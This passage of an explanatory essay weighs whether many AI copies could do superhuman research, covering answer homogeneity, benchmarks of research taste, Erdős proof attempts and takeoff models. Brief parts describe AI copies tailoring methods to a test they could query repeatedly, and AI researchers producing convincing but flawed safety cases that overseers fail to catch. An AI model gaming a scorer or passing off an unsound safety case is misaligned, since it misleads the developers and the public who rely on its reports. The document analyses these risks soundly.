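Different models also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each. They scored the similarity of two answers with a program that represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers. Identical texts score 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same family wrote an identical motto for a social media page.

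For comparison, answers to unrelated requests score only about 0.11. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is very weak, because two answers to the same request share a subject and a style even if their ideas differ, as two metaphors might if one compared time to a river and the other to a thief. They found that pairs like this had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

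When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. People might choose rivers nearly as often, but neither team had human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

Studies that do include people have found their ideas more varied than those of AI models. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared product and other ideas from four earlier studies and found the AI-generated ones less diverse in all four. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), 98.8% of 990 human ideas were distinct, compared with 47.8% of 990 from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The gap was somewhat smaller on a second measure of diversity, with 11.6 for the human ideas and 6.9 for GPT-4o's. Many of these comparisons used GPT-4o or older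 models, so they may exaggerate the difference between people and current models.

### Giving copies different starting points

The easiest way to get more variety is to reword the request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that told the model to be a poet known for startling imagery, and all five made the texts more varied. Among answers they could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of different ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could be due to chance. *IDEAFix* (2026) likewise found that some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models' ideas remained similar.

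Copies can also read different papers before they start. For *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) generated 45,000 research ideas with ten models, giving each model either a set of eight papers or none. Ideas based on the same eight papers were 6% to 18% less varied than ideas generated without papers. But for four of the five ways of choosing the sets, pooled ideas based on different sets were 10% to 18% more varied than ideas generated without papers. Average quality and novelty changed little.

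Those figures are for models released in 2025. The 2026 versions produced more varied ideas without reading papers than their predecessors did, and reading papers no longer increased variety on average.

Another method is to describe a different researcher to each copy. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), a model suggested one research direction for each of 24 researchers, and 22 of the directions were distinct. Two repeats among 24 is about what one would expect from a pool of only 130 equally likely ideas. Kornish and Ulrich estimated that students' product ideas came from pools of 1,100 to 2,800, although they used a different test for whether two ideas were the same.

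Variety seems to improve results when copies do research over several days. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The copies ran their own experiments and shared findings on a forum. When all nine had the same instructions, they soon concentrated on a few methods. When the researchers gave each copy a different starting direction, the copies kept exploring more methods, improved faster and finished with a better result.

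The copies' best method scored 0.97, where 0 means no better than the weak model and 1 means as good as training with correct answers. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The copies took five days and about $18,000. But they could submit as many solutions as they liked to the test that produced the score, which let them tailor their methods to it. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on a larger Anthropic model, it brought no clear improvement.

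They suggest that such research may need diversity more than taste (skill at choosing what to try). This is plausible when a test scores every method within hours, but less so when each attempt takes a year or when nobody can score the result.

### What would repetition cost?

None of these studies measured ρ, the correlation between the quality of different attempts. Similar texts don't imply a high ρ, because two nearly identical proofs may differ in the one step that makes the argument work. Any correction for correlated attempts therefore has to assume a value for ρ.

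Suppose ρ is 0.7 for AI copies and 0.2 for people, the quality of both groups' attempts follows the same normal curve, and somebody can always tell which attempt is best. The table shows how many people, each making one attempt, would on average produce a best attempt as good as that of the AI copies.

| AI copies | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 67 |
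| 1,000,000 | 410 |

With these values, running ten times as many copies is like hiring about 2.5 times as many people. If giving the copies different starting points lowered their ρ from 0.7 to 0.4, 1,000 copies would be worth about 240 people instead of 26.

A better model could help even more. If its attempts were one standard deviation better on average and ρ stayed at 0.7, 1,000 copies would be worth about 620 people, which is more than a million copies of the original model would be worth. These numbers depend on the assumed values.

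### More attempts or a better model?

Repeated attempts are most useful when a computer can check the answers. Brown and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models solve more coding and reasoning problems if they get many attempts at each. Si and colleagues cite this result to support generating thousands of ideas.

If each attempt at a problem has a chance p of success, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as k grows. But across a large set of problems, the share still unsolved often falls much more slowly, roughly as a power of k. The usual explanation is that the set mixes easy and hard problems. The easy ones are solved early, and those left have ever smaller values of p.

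For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average share unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 9% after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. If very hard problems are more common, the share might fall as k to the power of −0.3, so ten times as many attempts would only halve it. The foundation can't use a curve like this to work out how many attempts its own conjecture needs, because the curve averages over problems with very different values of p.

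A recent test in mathematics gives some idea how widely those chances vary. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 unsolved problems that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. The mathematician Thomas Bloom picked them from 652 open ones as the most interesting and apparently difficult. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had models write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. This removes the problem of choosing among proofs but makes the task harder. A model's 18-page disproof of another Erdős conjecture ran to 1.2 million lines in Lean.

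Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports further attempts by GPT-6 Astra, many with larger budgets. The table combines these with the original run.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
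|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

GPT-6 Astra solved two problems every time, three some of the time and the other 56 never, so repeated attempts helped only with those three, one of which dates from 1931. The cost per problem solved was about $10,000 in the original run and about $44,000 across all the attempts. Larger budgets may explain some of the extra solutions, because every success on those three problems cost at least $300.

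After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom counted three distinct arguments among the six solutions to problem 74 and three among the four solutions to problem 126. The two solutions to problem 1 were essentially the same. So copies of one model can find different arguments for the same result, but they also produce the same argument more than once.

The comparison between models suggests that a stronger model matters more than a few extra attempts. The four models other than GPT-6 Astra solved nothing in 272 attempts in total, even though one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, costs about half as much to run as GPT-6 Astra and could do about twice as much work for $300. Eight of the failed attempts were on problems 74 and 126, which GPT-6 Astra solved every time.

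But eight failures are still compatible with an average success rate of up to about 30%. At that rate, a weaker model would have a 95% chance of solving either problem in eight or nine attempts. Epoch AI would have to give the weaker models many attempts at the same problem to find out how many they need to match GPT-6 Astra.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI noted in September that AI companies disclose little about the experiments behind such results, so it is unclear how much of the progress came from better models and how much from more attempts.

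### Choosing among ideas that nobody can check

Lean can check a proof, but somebody has to judge in advance which question is worth a year of work, and such judgements can be misleading. Si and colleagues found that expert reviewers rated the novelty of AI-generated ideas at 5.6 out of 10, compared with 4.8 for ideas by human experts.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas. Reviewers' scores fell much more for the AI-generated ideas than for the human ones after execution, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. A laboratory that chose ideas by their scores before execution would have favoured the AI-generated ones.

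AI copies might do the judging too. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models prefer the same proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do. They built the test in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions.
2. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four people scoring each one.
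3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence after the discussion. They allowed each proposal in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher's preference in 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Other researchers, who hadn't taken part in the same discussion, agreed in an estimated 77%. This figure measures agreement between experts, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better.

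Even the 60% may be partly luck. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on 92 pairs, and if all 19 had guessed, the best would score about 60% on average. But Claude Fable 5 scored 48% when it did little reasoning and 60% when it did the most, which is some evidence of real skill. Models' choices also changed depending on which proposal came first.

Before the filtering, when the experts had scored proposals alone, two of them preferred the same one only 53% of the time. Some had misread a proposal, while others disagreed about how well a technique would work or how to weigh importance against novelty. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements researchers made with strong confidence after discussion. The 77% therefore applies to unusually clear choices, and a laboratory would also have to make unclear ones.

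The 53% gives a rough estimate of selection accuracy, r. Suppose each expert's score is a proposal's quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal curves. If two experts agree 53% of the time, their scores have a correlation of about 0.09. This correlation is r², so r is about 0.31. If AI copies wrote 1,000 independent proposals and one such expert chose among them, the expected gain would be about one standard deviation, the same as choosing from four with perfect judgement. With a million proposals, the expected gain would be about the same as choosing from nine with perfect judgement.

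## Would many human-level AI researchers do superhuman research?

A company with an AI system as good as its best human researcher could have many researchers of that quality, because it could run as many copies as its chips allowed. People disagree about how much faster its research would go. They also use "human-level" to mean either a typical person, a typical researcher or the best researcher in a company.

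### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary AI companies. Each has the same total computing power, equal to running 10 million H100s (Nvidia AI chips) for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | one week | one year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
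| Ability | nobody above the median of a leading AI company | the usual mix | everyone world-class |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after 200,000 AI copies have taken over its research. Each copy does as much work in a calendar year as a person does in 50, partly because it never sleeps.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. They argue that the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so AutomatedCorp should make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is about 20 times. Progress here means better methods of building AI, as opposed to more chips.

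Someone who thinks SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why extra labour stops helping at roughly the level human companies have now. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than people and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. An ordinary human company would look to these aliens much as AutomatedCorp looks to us, and they might wrongly conclude that it could hardly do better than their own companies.

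The argument makes two guesses consistent with each other but provides no evidence for either. Nobody has run a company like SlowCorp, and a reader who thinks it would do a third as well as NormalCorp has no reason to expect a twentyfold gain from AutomatedCorp.

### Is the step up as large as the step down?

Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why the two steps might differ. They made the staff five times larger in the first step and fifty times larger in the second, because extra staff get in one another's way more as a company grows. They assume a parallelization exponent (λ) of 0.7 for the first increase and 0.3 for the second, so each increase makes research about three times as fast.

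A week may also be too short for a fair comparison. People need time to start a project and remember where they left off, so they probably get less done in 50 separate weeks than in a year. This makes SlowCorp look worse and exaggerates what AutomatedCorp would gain.

The most important difference between the companies here is in how many exceptional researchers they have. SlowCorp has lost all its above-median researchers, while AutomatedCorp has far more researchers than NormalCorp, all about as good as NormalCorp's best. If a handful of people at NormalCorp choose the right direction for everyone else, losing them could ruin SlowCorp, but having 200,000 researchers like them might help AutomatedCorp only a little. If research is instead a chain of steps that must all succeed, as in the O-ring model, raising everyone to the level of the best could help a lot.

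Greenblatt and Lifland also consider whether a company needs a balance between labour and computing power. By analogy, a farm would lose most of its wheat with a hundredth of its usual water, but gain little with a hundred times as much. They doubt that this matters much, because AI research used more than ten million times as much computing power in 2025 as it had 12 years earlier, and neither labour nor computing power had become useless. But that growth came mainly from adding chips, so it can't show what happens when a company adds labour and keeps the same chips.

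Finally, they assume that the copies think differently enough from one another to find the best ideas, but present-day copies often don't. With the correlations assumed in the earlier table (0.7 for copies and 0.2 for people), the best attempt from 200,000 copies would only match the best attempt from 67 to 410 people of the same average ability.

### What would numbers add on their own?

If AutomatedCorp had 200,000 people of ordinary ability working at ordinary speed, its research would be 3.2 times as fast as NormalCorp's with λ = 0.3, and 19 times as fast with λ = 0.75. So the guess of a twentyfold gain doesn't come mainly from the number of researchers unless λ is much higher than Greenblatt and Lifland assume.

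Speed looks far more valuable. Doing 50 years of work in one year would produce 50 times the progress if computing power were never a limit. The gain from numbers raises this to about 160 times, before counting the copies' greater ability. Greenblatt and Lifland's guess is an eighth of this, so they must expect a shortage of computing power to cancel most of the gain. AutomatedCorp has 1/2,500 as much computing power as NormalCorp for each hour of research work. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its chips to run the copies. Each researcher could run very few experiments, though they would have plenty of time to think about each one.

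Even the modest gain from adding researchers may not continue as the staff grows. With λ at 0.3, every tenfold increase in researchers doubles the speed of research, however many there are already. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible, because no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

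Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, proposes a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods for dividing research into tasks, coordinating the people or AI systems that do them, and combining the results. An accurate factory simulator would raise the ceiling, because engineers could test many changes at once. Better software for running teams of AI agents would also raise it.

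Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, can use at most 10,000 and has a λ of 0.4. If it grows to a million researchers, it progresses 16 times as fast under the ordinary research equation. With the ceiling, it progresses only 2.5 times as fast, and the last 990,000 researchers add nothing until somebody finds a way to use them.

The ceiling matters most when AI systems improve AI research, because better methods let a company run more copies, which then find still better methods. Trammell describes three cases, on the assumption that this loop would accelerate if there were no ceiling:

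1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as usable research effort would otherwise grow, the ceiling makes no difference.
2. If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology being researched, progress keeps accelerating at a lower rate.
3. If it improves only fast enough for steady percentage growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

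Past data can't easily show which case applies. Trammell thinks fields have usually lacked researchers rather than ways to use them, so most fields have probably never reached the ceiling. He also expects AI to raise the ceiling sharply at first, because a new AI copy starts with everything the others know and can share code and results with them immediately, but a single large rise wouldn't remove the ceiling.

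Similarity between copies makes the problem worse. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects developers will eventually make copies more varied than an equally large group of people, because they can retrain a copy far more thoroughly than anyone can re-educate a person.

He also proposes an experiment that would give larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure each group's progress in a fixed time. This would separate the effect of crowding from that of a problem getting harder as work on it continues. Wen and colleagues' experiment with nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 was similar, but it varied the copies' starting directions instead of their number.

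### Organisations made of copies

A company can also organise its copies to do more than repeat one another's attempts. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), treats large groups of AI systems as one of four routes to artificial superintelligence. The other three are more computing power and data, new kinds of AI, and AI that improves itself.

One demanding definition of superintelligence requires a system to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using the technology of 2010. The system must do this at least about ten times as fast as the experts, and in virtually every field. A group of 50,000 experts would put in 500,000 years of work over the decade. AutomatedCorp's copies put in 10 million years of work every calendar year, so they would easily pass a test based on hours alone,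 at least in AI research.

But AutomatedCorp's copies are world-class researchers, whereas Genewein and colleagues start with systems that match the median person at most mental tasks. Their standard for the human experts is the best result the group could achieve, even if one member achieves it alone. A group of median-level systems would therefore have to beat exceptional scientists as well as large teams. More hours of work are enough for sorting photographs of galaxies but may not be enough for the foundation's conjecture.

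Genewein and colleagues nevertheless find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would together be superintelligent. They expect such a group to avoid many problems human organisations have. For example, a chief executive who could talk to every employee would need few layers of management, and copies could share what they learn without writing a textbook.

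Genewein and colleagues think human groups outperform individuals because members work in parallel and because they specialise, so each knows things the others don't. Groups of AI systems today gain mainly from working in parallel. Their specialisation is often superficial, since a developer may simply tell one copy to act as a biologist and another as a statistician. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how much copies of the same language model can gain from working as a group.

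Specialisation can also help an exceptional person without replacing them. Einstein couldn't have developed general relativity, they write, if he had needed to farm or hunt for food. Similarly, thousands of ordinary copies could take over the routine work of one unusually good researcher.

The report also describes an "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn mostly from concepts people have already formed, and they may be unable to form new ones from raw data. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a large group of fast copies might still go far beyond human level even if no single copy did. That seems plausible for problems that can be solved with existing concepts. But if a discovery needs a new concept and no copy can form one, no number of copies would be enough, however well they work together.

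### More copies or abler ones?

The standard research equation can't represent such a barrier because it adds all researchers into one total. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out the equation's odd implication that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

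Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress:

- Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all.
- Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Raising it has the same effect as running more copies.

People do the tasks AI can't. Doing more of one task only partly makes up for doing less of another, so the tasks left to people limit total research output. The table shows research capacity as a multiple of what the human staff could do without AI, using Tadepalli's formula and his main estimate of how far tasks can replace one another.

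| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to 100 times the human staff | AI labour equal to 10,000 times the human staff | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 68 | 315 | 370 |
| 99% | 101 | 7,800 | 134,000 |

Running a hundred times as many copies of an AI adds only 8% to research capacity if the AI can do half the tasks, but multiplies capacity by 77 if it can do 99% of them. Improving the AI's ability also adds more capacity when there are more copies. If AI labour is 100 times the human staff, going from 90% to 99% of tasks raises capacity by about half, because the copies have to spread over more tasks. If AI labour is 10,000 times the human staff, the same improvement raises capacity 25-fold.

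Tadepalli uses the model to ask whether AI could cause a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating with no new chips or human researchers. This requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. He estimates from recent data that each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain required. Each doubling also multiplies the limit that human-only tasks place on research capacity by about 11, far more than required.

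These estimates are very uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, varying each input, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the inputs only cover the range of published estimates. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations, which suggests that the supply of AI labour may be a bigger obstacle than its ability.

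That conclusion depends on how he defines and measures ability. He counts any improvement at a task AI can already do as efficiency, so within a single task, enough mediocre work still equals one brilliant piece of work. Tadepalli accepts this as more reasonable for a single task than for research as a whole. But if one of the tasks is finding the key idea for a proof, his model has the same problem as the equation he criticises.

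He measures AI's capability by how long a skilled person needs for the tasks it can do, using data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. He estimates that each time this task length doubles, AI can take over about 60% of the remaining work. On this measure, an idea that comes to one exceptional scientist in an afternoon, and to nobody else, would count as a short task. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which is the main constraint at AutomatedCorp.

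### What is a top researcher's taste worth?

If computing power for experiments is scarce, choosing the right ones matters more. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which Lifland helped develop, therefore treats research taste separately from coding. In this model, a company's research effort is its average taste multiplied by the rate at which it runs experiments.

The model first estimates when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding, and then when its research taste will match the top human researcher's. The developers call a system at the second stage a "superhuman AI researcher", although its taste is no better than the best person's. It can replace every human researcher at the company.

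The model's developers assume that taste follows a log-normal distribution, in which a one-in-a-thousand researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from the same experiments as a median one. They support the shape of this distribution with a survey of only 12 people, and they warn readers not to rely heavily on it. Still, Sinatra and colleagues' estimates imply a similar ratio in physics, where a one-in-a-thousand physicist's Q, the fixed factor that multiplies the luck of each paper, is 4.1 times the median.

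Better coders can't easily make up for poor research taste. The developers are very unsure how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour and the same computing power. Their 90% range is 2 to 201 times as fast. At the bottom of this range, no number of coders could make up for a 3.7-fold difference in taste.

Because the model averages everyone's taste, though, it oddly implies that a single exceptional researcher hardly matters but that copies of that person are very valuable. If a laboratory with 1,000 researchers replaced its best one with a median one, its average taste would fall by only 0.25%. If it replaced all 1,000 with copies of the best one, the average would rise 3.4-fold.

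A reader objected that the model's use of an average greatly understates the contribution of the best researchers, because they set directions for everyone else. One of the developers replied that they had meant to replace the average with something better but hadn't had time. Replacing it could greatly reduce the estimated benefit of copying. If the laboratory's best researcher already chose every experiment, the laboratory's effective taste would be 3.7 from the start, and copying that person wouldn't raise it. In practice, one person can't closely supervise 1,000 people's experiments, so copies would probably help somewhat.

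The model also allows AI taste to go beyond the human range. If better taste kept multiplying the value of each experiment at the same rate, a system nine standard deviations above the median would get about 50 times as much value from each one. The model's limits on taste eventually slow this growth, but nobody has observed a researcher that far above the median. If taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, AI progress can keep accelerating through better taste alone. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't separate taste from coding, and METR acknowledges that progress after full automation could therefore be faster than its model predicts.

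### Testing taste against human experts

Until recently, forecasters had to guess how good AI's research taste was. Baig and colleagues compared models' preferences among research proposals with those of experts. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, instead scored models on the results of the experiments they chose. Their test has eight problems in AI research, such as selecting the best training data from a large collection. Each attempt works as follows:

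1. The model being tested reads the problem and describes an experiment in words. It isn't allowed to write the code.
2. A second AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. It does this job in every attempt, so differences in coding ability don't affect the comparison.
3. The first model uses the result to plan the next experiment. It continues until it has used 40 hours on one H100 chip or 120 hours have passed.
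4. Jaffe and Sherburn score its final submission on data that it hasn't seen.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 people with research experience related to the problems, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid them to study the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each problem under the same limits, with Claude Opus 4.8 as their coder. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each problem for the comparison.

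A model's compute multiplier measures how efficiently it uses the chip. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there were only eight problems and the models did far better on some than on others. Each attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person.

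The experts were strong, but the comparison doesn't show that Claude Opus 5.5 has better taste than an exceptional scientist. Each problem had an average of three experts, and the best of them would typically be about 0.85 standard deviations above the average expert if their results followed a normal curve. The experts also had at most five days to work on problems that someone else had chosen.

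| | Compute multiplier | Final score relative to the best expert |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time before December 2025 | 14 months | 14.6 months |
| Doubling time since December 2025 | 3 months | 14.6 months |

The leading models have quickly become more efficient at reaching a given result, but their final results have improved more slowly and at a steady rate. The compute multiplier can't show how far a model goes beyond the best expert, because it measures progress only up to that expert's score. If a funder cares most about the best result, the trend in final results is more relevant.

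Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had invented anything. They had Claude Fable 5 classify 540 final submissions by 18 models and about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts. It found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The better submissions mostly combined or adapted known methods. The same was true of the human experts' submissions, none of which counted as inventions either. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether the models or the experts would be more likely to make a breakthrough.

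People had one clear advantage over Claude Fable 5.1. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to treat a chance result as a real improvement.

Every problem also came with a reliable score, usually available within ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance, and it probably overstates the models' disadvantage, because the experts had worked with the scores. But outside these tests, researchers often have to devise their own measure of success. TasteVal also doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

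When Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent trend into the AI Futures model, the share of simulations in which taste alone kept AI progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend continues and also holds for much larger experiments, and that AI gets better at choosing problems as quickly as it gets better at designing experiments.

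TasteVal also shows why better taste can help more than extra copies. Each attempt used one chip and ran one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same result in half the time. A company with more chips and copies could run many experiments at once, but it would still have to wait for the results of one round before planning the next.

### Automated researchers at work

AI systems have also competed with people on complete research projects. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI researchers that tried to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in a language model, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), without making the model less capable. They proposed training methods and data, and the best methods also worked on a test they hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

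Twenty-eight experienced human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests, and their methods did worse than the best AI ones. Giving the AI researchers the humans' ideas to start from didn't improve the AIs' results, which suggests that human guidance added little on these problems.

But the human researchers developed "one-shot" methods, which suggests they couldn't keep revising them in response to the scores. If the AI researchers could, part of their success came from more attempts rather than better ideas. A laboratory that only wants to correct the behaviour may not care about the difference.

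*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, is far harder to check. There is no agreed way to test answers to some of its central questions, and people struggle to supervise the work. AI researchers could therefore make a convincing case that a new system is safe, with errors that neither they nor the people checking it notice, and the developer would then release an unsafe system, fully confident that it was safe.

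Adding copies of a model might not help if they all share the same blind spot. A company could ask a thousand copies to review a flawed safety case, and every one of them could approve it.
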